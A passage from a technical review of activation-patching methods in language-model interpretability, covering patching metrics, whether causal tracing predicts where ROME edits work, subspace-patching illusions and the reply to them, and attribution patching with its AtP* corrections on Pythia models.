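The MLP peak also depends on patching several layers together. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP output had almost no effect, so they used sliding-window patching, restoring ten consecutive layers at a time and plotting each result at the middle of the window. Their highest MLP score, plotted at layer 17, comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model.

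A researcher could instead patch the layers one at a time and add up the scores. For a window of five layers centred on layer l, with I for the effect of a patch, the two quantities are

window score = I({l−2, l−1, l, l+1, l+2})

summed score = I(l−2) + I(l−1) + I(l) + I(l+1) + I(l+2)

The score from patching a window of layers together would equal the sum of the single-layer scores if each layer's effect were independent of the others. In the original setting, with noise corruption and probability as the metric, Zhang and Nanda found that the window score peaked at 1.40 times the summed score for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single-layer patching showed only a weak peak at layer 15.

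Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why patching a window of layers can score higher than the sum of its single-layer patches. Restoring the whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, and several layers may jointly perform a computation that none can do alone. A third reason applies when the metric is probability, which is not linear in the logits. For example, if the correct token starts at 2% and each of five layers adds 0.5 to its logit, each layer alone raises the probability by about 1.3 points, for a sum of 6.3, but all five together raise it by 17.9 points. The window score is almost three times the sum even though the layers do not interact. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also found a gap with logit difference.

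A window score therefore measures the effect of patching the whole window and gives little information about its central layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. Park and Jo still restored windows in 2026, for the same reason as Meng and colleagues. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how vision-language models read values from bar charts, reports results for single layers and for windows of two and four layers.

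### Detecting heads in the name task

Zhang and Nanda also tested these choices on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where they could compare the results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Across 500 prompts, they corrupted only S2, the second mention of the subject, either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the indirect object's name, which reverses the correct answer. They then restored one head's output at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

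| Corruption of S2 | Metric | Heads that helped | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
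| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head detected in the table belongs to the 26-head circuit, but all six settings missed most of the circuit, including name movers 9.6 and 10.0. Noise with probability or KL divergence also missed 9.9.

The choice of which tokens to corrupt explains much of this. When Zhang and Nanda left S2 alone and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, patching with either logit difference or KL divergence identified all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads. Because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt, restoring a head that copies her name can bring it back, but restoring one that only steers attention cannot.

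Noise also gave one result with the wrong sign. Head 0.10 helps on clean prompts by attending from S2 to S1, but it appeared to hurt when measured by probability or KL divergence. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because a head in the first layer reads the noised embedding directly.

The name movers also behaved abnormally under noise. Their average attention to the indirect object fell from 0.58 on clean prompts to 0.26, close to their 0.21 on S1. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference under token replacement (a recovery fraction of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda treat this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing the information. They recommend token replacement wherever suitable prompts exist, and trying several choices of which tokens to corrupt.

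### How the metrics differ

The choice of metric alone can hide a component, as it did with head 11.10. After token replacement, the average probability of the original indirect object was only 0.03. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, short of the detection threshold of about 0.027. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and both negative name movers were still detected using logit difference but not using probability.

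Probability also distorts positive effects. Suppose a patch adds 2 to the correct token's logit and changes no other logit. If the token's probability was p, the softmax multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e², or about 7.39. The new probability is

p′ = e²p / (1 − p + e²p)

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
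|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 1.17% | +1.0 | +1.99 | +2 |
| 14% | 54.6% | +40.6 | +1.36 | +2 |
| 50% | 88.1% | +38.1 | +0.57 | +2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 | +0.01 | +2 |

The same contribution from a component can therefore change the probability by 1 point or about 40, depending on where the model started. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of that stream. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but not to a probability.

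Log-probability, the logarithm of the correct token's probability, closely follows the token's logit while the token is unlikely, then flattens out as it becomes likely. It also rises when a patch lowers the logits of competing tokens, so it can't distinguish support for the right answer from suppression of wrong ones. Logit difference isolates the choice between two candidates, which neither probability nor log-probability can do.

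Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct token ranks first, changes only when a patch moves that token into or out of first place. If ten components each contribute a tenth of the change needed, accuracy may change only for the one that crosses the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an Eiffel Tower patching experiment in GPT-2 medium. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and otherwise stayed flat, while a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a large jump in probability. They consider accuracy better suited to checking a finished circuit than to finding its parts.

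KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

KL(clean, patched) = Σ P_clean(t) × log( P_clean(t) / P_patched(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Zhang and Nanda score a patch by how much it reduces this divergence from its value in the corrupted run. The metric does not require choosing a wrong answer, and it penalises any departure from the clean output, including one that makes the model better at the task. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

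### When logit difference misleads

When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend it, but its value depends on which wrong token is chosen. Suppose the clean logits are 10 for "Paris", 4 for "Rome" and 9 for "Lyon", and a noising patch lowers only "Paris", to 8. The logit difference falls from 6 to 4 against "Rome", a loss of 33%, and from 1 to −1 against "Lyon", a loss of 200%. Corrupting a prompt with noise makes the choice harder because the noised prompt has no correct answer to serve as the wrong token. Zhang and Nanda used the correct answer to the matching replacement prompt.

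The metric also excludes every token outside the comparison. If a patch raised the logit for "the" to 12 in this example, the model would output neither city, but the logit difference would stay the same.

A more serious problem arises in denoising, where a patch can score well by damaging the model. After token replacement, the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. Suppose its logits are 8 for "Rome" and 2 for "Paris", a difference of −6, and the clean difference is +6. A patch that wrecked the computation and gave every token the same logit would bring the difference to 0, for a recovery fraction of

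(0 − (−6)) / (6 − (−6)) = 0.5

The patch would appear to restore half of the behaviour while carrying no information about Paris. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability of "Paris" would be 0.002%. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, probability, log-probability and accuracy do not produce this false positive.

They recommend looking at the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately. In the example, this would show that the whole gain came from a drop in the value for "Rome". They also advise calculating several metrics for each patch, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

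Many papers from 2025 and 2026 report more than one measure. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) studies how an assigned persona changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It subtracts the mean logit of all four options from the logit of the correct one, which avoids choosing a single wrong answer. Because the mean includes the correct option, the score is three-quarters of the gap between that option and the average of the other three. The paper also records whether the patch gives the correct option the highest logit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also reports the share of trials in which a patch changes the model's first token.

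Some prompts have many valid answers. For example, "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" can be completed with any later year. For such prompts, *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports an additional metric, the total probability of the valid completions minus that of the invalid ones. This metric does not depend on one pair of tokens, but it reintroduces the distortions of measuring in probabilities.

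Answers longer than one token need another adjustment. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores each answer by summing its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the preceding tokens. It then takes the difference between the original and alternative answers' scores and reports the recovery fraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, combines a similar recovery ratio with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with an upper bound of ln 2.

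Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, output a single number, so researchers don't have to choose which tokens to compare. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that patches activations between a preferred and a rejected answer and measures the change in that number. The software can also flag patched activations far from those the model normally produces, which addresses Zhang and Nanda's concern about noise.

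### Does the traced layer predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues supported their claim about the middle layers by changing facts in the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value v, which carries what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key k* retrieves it:

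W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, which gives W_new k* = v*

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps limit damage to other facts. Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the old value. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when they were made at the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation.

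They had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, an edit at a layer should work better for facts with a high tracing score there. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, restoring MLPs in windows of five layers, and recorded for each layer the largest share of the lost probability that restoration at any token recovered. Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. They then edited each fact at several layers and scored the result as

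rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing and editing scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Tracing alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

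ROME nearly always succeeded, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain in these figures. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results and edit success had their strongest positive relationship when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, the task most similar to causal tracing. The main result also held when Hase and colleagues overwrote activations with zeros instead of using noise.

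In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact during a run, while an edit tests where a change can override that information. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Many layers may be able to store a fact even though only some do. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Later work weakens the reverse inference, from a successful edit to the location of a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They picked the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. With a standard edit, these heads clearly outperformed random ones. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen 16, and both did nearly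 as well as retraining the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own. Wang and Veitch chose heads with a classifier rather than by patching, so the result does not test causal tracing directly, but it undercuts the use of successful edits to confirm a location.

Park and Jo compared tracing with editing again in 2026. They found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so they chose where to edit each model by testing different layers.

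## When a patch scores well through a pathway the model does not normally use

An edit can change a fact in a layer where tracing finds little sign of that fact. Patching only part of a component's activation can mislead in a similar way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda found that patching a single direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small removes nearly half the logit difference on the name-completion task, whereas patching the whole layer slightly improves the model's performance.

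### Patching one direction

Many researchers think that models store a feature, such as which of two names came first, as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of neurons. Subspace patching tests this idea. It replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, or a small set of directions, and leaves the rest at the target prompt's value. For a direction v of length 1,

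h_patched = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

where v·h measures how far the activation h extends along v.

Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model give the answer that a hypothesis predicts. The training depends only on the model's output, so it favours any direction that produces the predicted answer, regardless of the pathway involved.

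### How two inert directions combine

A patch along v changes the output only if the source and target activations differ along v and changing the activation along v affects the output. One part of v can meet the first condition while a different part meets the second. Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if changing the activation along it never affects the output, and dormant if changing the activation along it could affect the output but its value is nearly the same on all ordinary prompts.

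Suppose a component has two neurons with activations (a, b), and the logit difference is 3 + b. The first neuron is disconnected. Its activation is 2 on the target prompt and −2 on the source prompt, but no later part of the model reads it. The second is dormant, with an activation of 0 on both prompts. The direction halfway between them is v = (0.707, 0.707). The target activation extends 1.41 along v and the source activation −1.41, so the patch moves the target by −2.83 along v:

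(2, 0) − 2.83 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, −2)

The second neuron now has an activation of −2, which it never has on an ordinary prompt, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 1.

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Logit difference | Percent logit-difference change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected neuron | (−2, 0) | 3 | 0% |
| Dormant neuron | (2, 0) | 3 | 0% |
| Both neurons in full | (−2, 0) | 3 | 0% |
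| The direction halfway between them | (0, −2) | 1 | 67% |

The patch has turned a difference that did not affect the output into one that does. If the patched direction v makes an angle α with the disconnected neuron's axis, the patch changes the dormant neuron's activation by cos α × sin α times the difference in the disconnected neuron's activation between the two prompts. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect tends towards an equal mix of the two neurons.

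### A direction in an unused layer

MLP layers contain many disconnected directions, which have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, a weight matrix maps the activations of each MLP's 3,072 neurons to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The disconnected directions make up the matrix's nullspace, which therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. The directions orthogonal to the nullspace make up the matrix's rowspace.

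The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads, which write a signal about name order, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP mattered little on its own. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, so "Mary" is the right answer to both. Because the order signal from the source prompt is wrong for the target prompt, a patch that transfers it should push the model towards "John". They trained directions with DAS on two sentence templates and tested them on a third, with new names, places and objects.

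| What they patched at the last token | Percent logit-difference change | Predictions flipped to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
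| The part that name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The part that name movers cannot read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The nullspace part of the MLP direction has no effect on its own, yet removing it cuts the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the geometry predicts. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for the matching test the researchers removed the part that does not affect the three name movers' queries. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect.

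The 46.7% drop shows that later layers would respond if the MLP wrote the patched signal, but not that the MLP writes it in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues checked this by measuring the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' choice between the two names. This output differed only weakly between the two name orders in ordinary runs, but differed strongly and in the opposite direction after the patch.

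Makelov and colleagues then replaced the layer's weights with random ones, trained a new direction on the resulting activations, patched along it, and added the change in output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so the effect depends mainly on the layer's position between two groups of heads that communicate through the residual stream. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that sit between communicating components.

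Larger subspaces have the same problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP gave a 62% change and flipped 13% of predictions. When the researchers split each of its directions into a nullspace part and a rowspace part and patched all 200 parts, these figures fell to 17% and 2%. The larger patch had less effect because it no longer tied the disconnected parts to the dormant ones.

### Facts and weight edits

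Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, trained a direction for each pair, and patched along it at the last subject token. The patches often made the model give the other subject's answer, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Patching only the direction's rowspace component, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

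They also connected these patches to ROME, the editing method described earlier. At the patched token, a patch along v adds a multiple of Wv to the MLP's output, where W is the layer's output matrix. A ROME edit to W also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, so for any such patch, some edit of ROME's form makes the same change to the layer's output at that token.

Changing activations along one direction can reproduce ROME's edits only approximately, though the researchers found a close match in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the nullspace part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found no link between tracing and editing.

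### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no later effect, so a direction that represents a feature well can have a large nullspace part. In their view, the patches reveal facts about how networks distribute information.

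They support this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron carries the input, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Its rowspace part is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. So a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine fails the control.

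However, this result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the vector would increase the loss, but it reduces it. With the vector rescaled to (0, 0.894, 0.447), the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the activations and the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes the control. The supposedly illusory direction, halfway between the first two neurons, also passes, because its rowspace part points the same way. The control therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, where the rowspace has only one dimension. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the rowspace has 768 dimensions. Wu and colleagues also note that the original code did rescale the parts.

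The results are also consistent with the MLP carrying the order signal in two subspaces whose effects cancel, and patching the whole layer cannot rule this out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, since nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair of subspaces. Their best evidence is the random-weights experiment, which produced the effect without any learned computation in the layer.

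Wu and colleagues also regard a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the percentage change in logit difference can be large even when the model's behaviour barely changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. That example doesn't fit the name task, where the logit difference averages about 3.3 on the test prompts. At that average, a 46.7% drop cuts the odds of the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

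Requiring a patch to flip predictions would have excluded the MLP direction, but also components that matter. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching the direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of predictions and patching the one in the MLP flipped 4%, much as in the original. They also trained a direction in each layer-8 head separately, and none flipped any predictions. Yet two of those heads, 8.6 and 8.10, are S-inhibition heads, and leaving either out of a joint patch of the layer's heads reduced the flip rate more than leaving out any of the others.

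Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. This weakens any claim about how the model normally represents facts, but it doesn't affect the name task, which was tested on new names and a new template. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 with Atticus Geiger, one of the reply's authors, added as a co-author and the word "illusion" still in its full title.

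### Patches that leave the natural distribution

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the dormant pathway as one case of a wider problem, which is that an intervention can produce activations unlike any the model has on real inputs. Gaussian noise does this, but even natural values can combine into an unnatural activation. Suppose all natural activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first neuron's value from one point on the circle and the second's from another can give a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle.

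Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Activating a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally works that way, but not necessarily the claim that the patch can control the model's behaviour.

Their example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ when this sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and it outputs 0 on every natural input. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. But only the third unit is active, and the network never uses that unit to recognise natural class-A inputs. The other class-B activation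 in the example is also classified as A after the change, but through a unit that some class-A inputs do use.

As a remedy, they add a penalty to the training of a DAS direction. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the feature values the patched activation should have, and call the average h_CL. The penalty is

½ ‖h_patched − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, h_CL)

The penalty is smaller when the patched activation is close to this average and points the same way. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of this penalty alone, instead of on the model's answers, reduced a measure of distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. The patches still produced the intended answer over 99% of the time. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of the penalty to ordinary DAS training also reduced the distance without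 lowering accuracy.

They also trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, and the directions trained with the penalty transferred better. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. The transfer tests used only synthetic data, and Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway.

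### Looking for hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance reveals which patches rely on a hidden pathway. They planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed later layers outside their normal state. The researchers switched the pathways off to see exactly which successful patches depended on them.

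Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to which patches succeeded only because of a planted pathway. On a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she", these patches tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, by both nearest-neighbour distance and the local measure that Grant and colleagues had used. When the planted pathways drove neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task got most of their effect from those pathways. In GPT-2 small, the share was at most 7% on a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, where the model's own signal was stronger.

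A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers worked better than distance at the patched site would suggest. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Liu and Chen also developed a test that needs no planted pathway. After a patch, they restrict each later MLP neuron at the last token to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. In unmodified models, no successful patch of a whole activation lost more than a typical natural logit difference. For ordinary DAS and the other standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successful patches did.

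They did find suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from using the direction it would normally choose or the main direction of variation in the activations. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes failed the test, but without a planted pathway there is no way to confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

The low rates elsewhere apply only to some kinds of hidden pathway. The test caught 80–94% of successes through planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual. Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had found a direction that passed their controls. Liu and Chen's results therefore provide little evidence about how often patches inside MLP layers activate dormant pathways.

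## Searching every neuron and attention head in Pythia-12B

The searches so far covered small sets of components, such as the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Finding the individual neurons behind a behaviour means testing millions of components, or billions in a large model on a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied ways to search them without patching each one, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their method estimates every component's score at once, then patches only those with the highest estimates. It can therefore miss a component with a real effect but a low estimate (a false negative).

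### The cost of an exact sweep

An exact sweep needs one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output, for each patch:

forward passes = components per position × token positions × prompt pairs

Chinchilla 70B, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, has 80 layers with 32,768 MLP neurons each. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the number of neurons to patch is

80 × 32,768 × 1,024 = 2,684,354,560

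Kramár and colleagues cite a figure of 2.7 billion forward passes for sweeping every neuron and attention head in Pythia-12B on one prompt pair. At 100 forward passes per second, the sweep would take about ten months for one pair and 85 years for a hundred.

Pythia-12B, the largest model tested, has 36 layers with 20,480 neurons and 40 attention heads each. Even a seven-token prompt gives 5.2 million neurons to patch, counting each neuron once per token position. A researcher can skip the neurons at positions before the first token that differs between the prompts, because their activations are the same in both runs.

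### Scoring every component from three passes

Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he worked on at Anthropic, introduced an approximation that needs much less compute. The method treats the model as a linear function of each activation and estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by a slope.

Take one prompt pair and one component n, and let f(a) be the metric on the clean prompt x when the researcher sets n to the value a. The exact noising effect is f(n(x′)) − f(n(x)), where x′ is the corrupted prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f near the clean activation by a straight line:

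f(n(x′)) ≈ f(n(x)) + (n(x′) − n(x))ᵀ ∂L/∂n

Here ∂L/∂n is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation, measured on the clean run. Subtracting f(n(x)) from both sides gives the estimate:

Î(n; x, x′) = (n(x′) − n(x))ᵀ ∂L/∂n

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 2.0 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.2, the estimated effect is 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3.

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give both activations for every component. One backward pass on the clean prompt gives every gradient, because backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer from the metric back to the input and computes the gradient for each activation along the way. Each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. Each exact patch, however, needs its own forward pass, because the later layers have to recompute their nonlinear functions from the new value.

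A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each of its 48 layers, so patching every head at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is therefore about 30,000 times as fast. For the model's neurons, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7.7 million.

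Because the estimates are linear, they add up within a layer, so the estimate for an attention layer equals the sum of the estimates for its heads. For the same reason, attribution patching leaves out any effect that appears only when two components change together. The same gradients can also score the edges between components.

Kramár and colleagues average exact scores over many prompt pairs and then take the absolute value. For the estimates, they take absolute values before averaging so that imprecise estimates with opposite signs don't cancel and hide an important component.

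Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close to the exact results for head outputs, queries, keys, values and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing a whole residual stream is a large change.

Layer norm makes the problem worse. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed length, so the gradient is zero in the direction of the stream. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and layer norm scales both to length 1. The true output after the patch is (0, 1), but the linear approximation gives (1, 1) because it adds the new content without removing the old. *Attribution Patching* suggests holding the scaling factor constant, which gives the right answer here. In a simplified model,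 Kramár and colleagues found that this generally helps when the two activations are more than 60 degrees apart but often hurts when they are close together.

### False negatives from saturated attention

Attribution patching underestimates an effect when the function is flat at the clean activation and steep further on. Attention weights can have this shape. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the score between that key and the query. The curve is almost flat where the weight is saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1.

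Suppose a head gives one token an attention weight of 0.999, and each unit of attention to that token adds 3 to the logit difference. Patching the token's key lowers its attention score by 10. The weight falls to 0.043, and the logit difference falls by 3 × 0.956, or 2.87. Attribution patching extrapolates from the slope of the sigmoid at the starting point, which is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. It therefore predicts that the weight will fall by 0.01 and the logit difference by 0.03, which is too small by a factor of about 96.

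Weights near zero cause the same problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The opposite error makes a component look too important, and it occurs when a patch moves an attention weight from a steep region to a flat one. This error matters less because patching the component exactly will expose it.

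Kramár and colleagues correct the estimates for queries and keys by recomputing the attention softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. If A stands for the head's attention weights, the corrected estimate is

Î = (A_patched − A_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂A

In the example, this gives −0.956 × 3 = −2.87, which equals the true effect. In a real model, the estimate still treats everything after the softmax as linear.

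The correction for queries combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the attention computation in one forward pass. Keys are harder because each key affects every query at the same or a later position. A direct calculation would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square because changing one key's score doesn't change the ratios between the other weights. If a patch raises one token's weight from 0.2 to 0.6, the other weights together fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so each one halves. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

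In Pythia-12B, many of the false negatives among attention components were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Most of the improvement in these components' rankings came from the correction.

### False negatives from cancelling effects

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that read its output. If the two effects have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, a small error in either one can eliminate most of the estimated total effect.

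Suppose patching a neuron changes the metric by −2.00 directly and by +1.80 through a later layer, for a total effect of −0.20. If attribution patching estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at +1.98, its estimate of the total is −0.02, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy of Kramár and colleagues, which they call GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each of the model's L layers. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes every path through that layer. With Î_ℓ for the estimate that leaves out layer ℓ, the new score on one prompt pair is

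GradDrop score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |Î_ℓ|

The sum runs over all L layers, but the divisor is L − 1 because leaving out the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

In a model with 36 layers, leaving out the layer that carries the indirect effect changes the example's estimate from −0.02 to −2.00. Leaving out the neuron's own layer gives 0, and leaving out any of the other 34 gives −0.02. The score is (2.00 + 34 × 0.02) / 35, or about 0.077. This is well below the true 0.20 but almost four times the magnitude of the original estimate, so the neuron moves up the list of components to check.

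GradDrop's 36 backward passes take much more compute than the attention correction, although reusing intermediate results cuts this by almost half. Kramár and colleagues also checked whether cancellation explained the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. Two of them fit this explanation, with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low estimate must have had another cause, such as cancellation between two indirect paths.

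### Tests on Pythia models

AtP* adds both corrections to attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues tested it on two sets of components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The first set was every MLP neuron at every position. They took each neuron's value after its nonlinearity, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate that function. The second was the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every position. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

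| Test | Clean prompt and answer | Corrupted prompt | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | "City: Barcelona, Country:" → "Spain" | Beijing replaces Barcelona | Neurons |
| Names | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" → "Jessica" | Ashley gives the drink | Attention |
| Random text | "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously" → "think" | An unrelated passage of equal length | Both |
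| Name set | 120 versions of the name task, with six names | A third name gives the drink | Attention |
| Article set | 100 prompts that call for "a", such as before "boat" | An object that takes "an", such as "apple" | Neurons |

In the city prompts, a line break separates the two fields.

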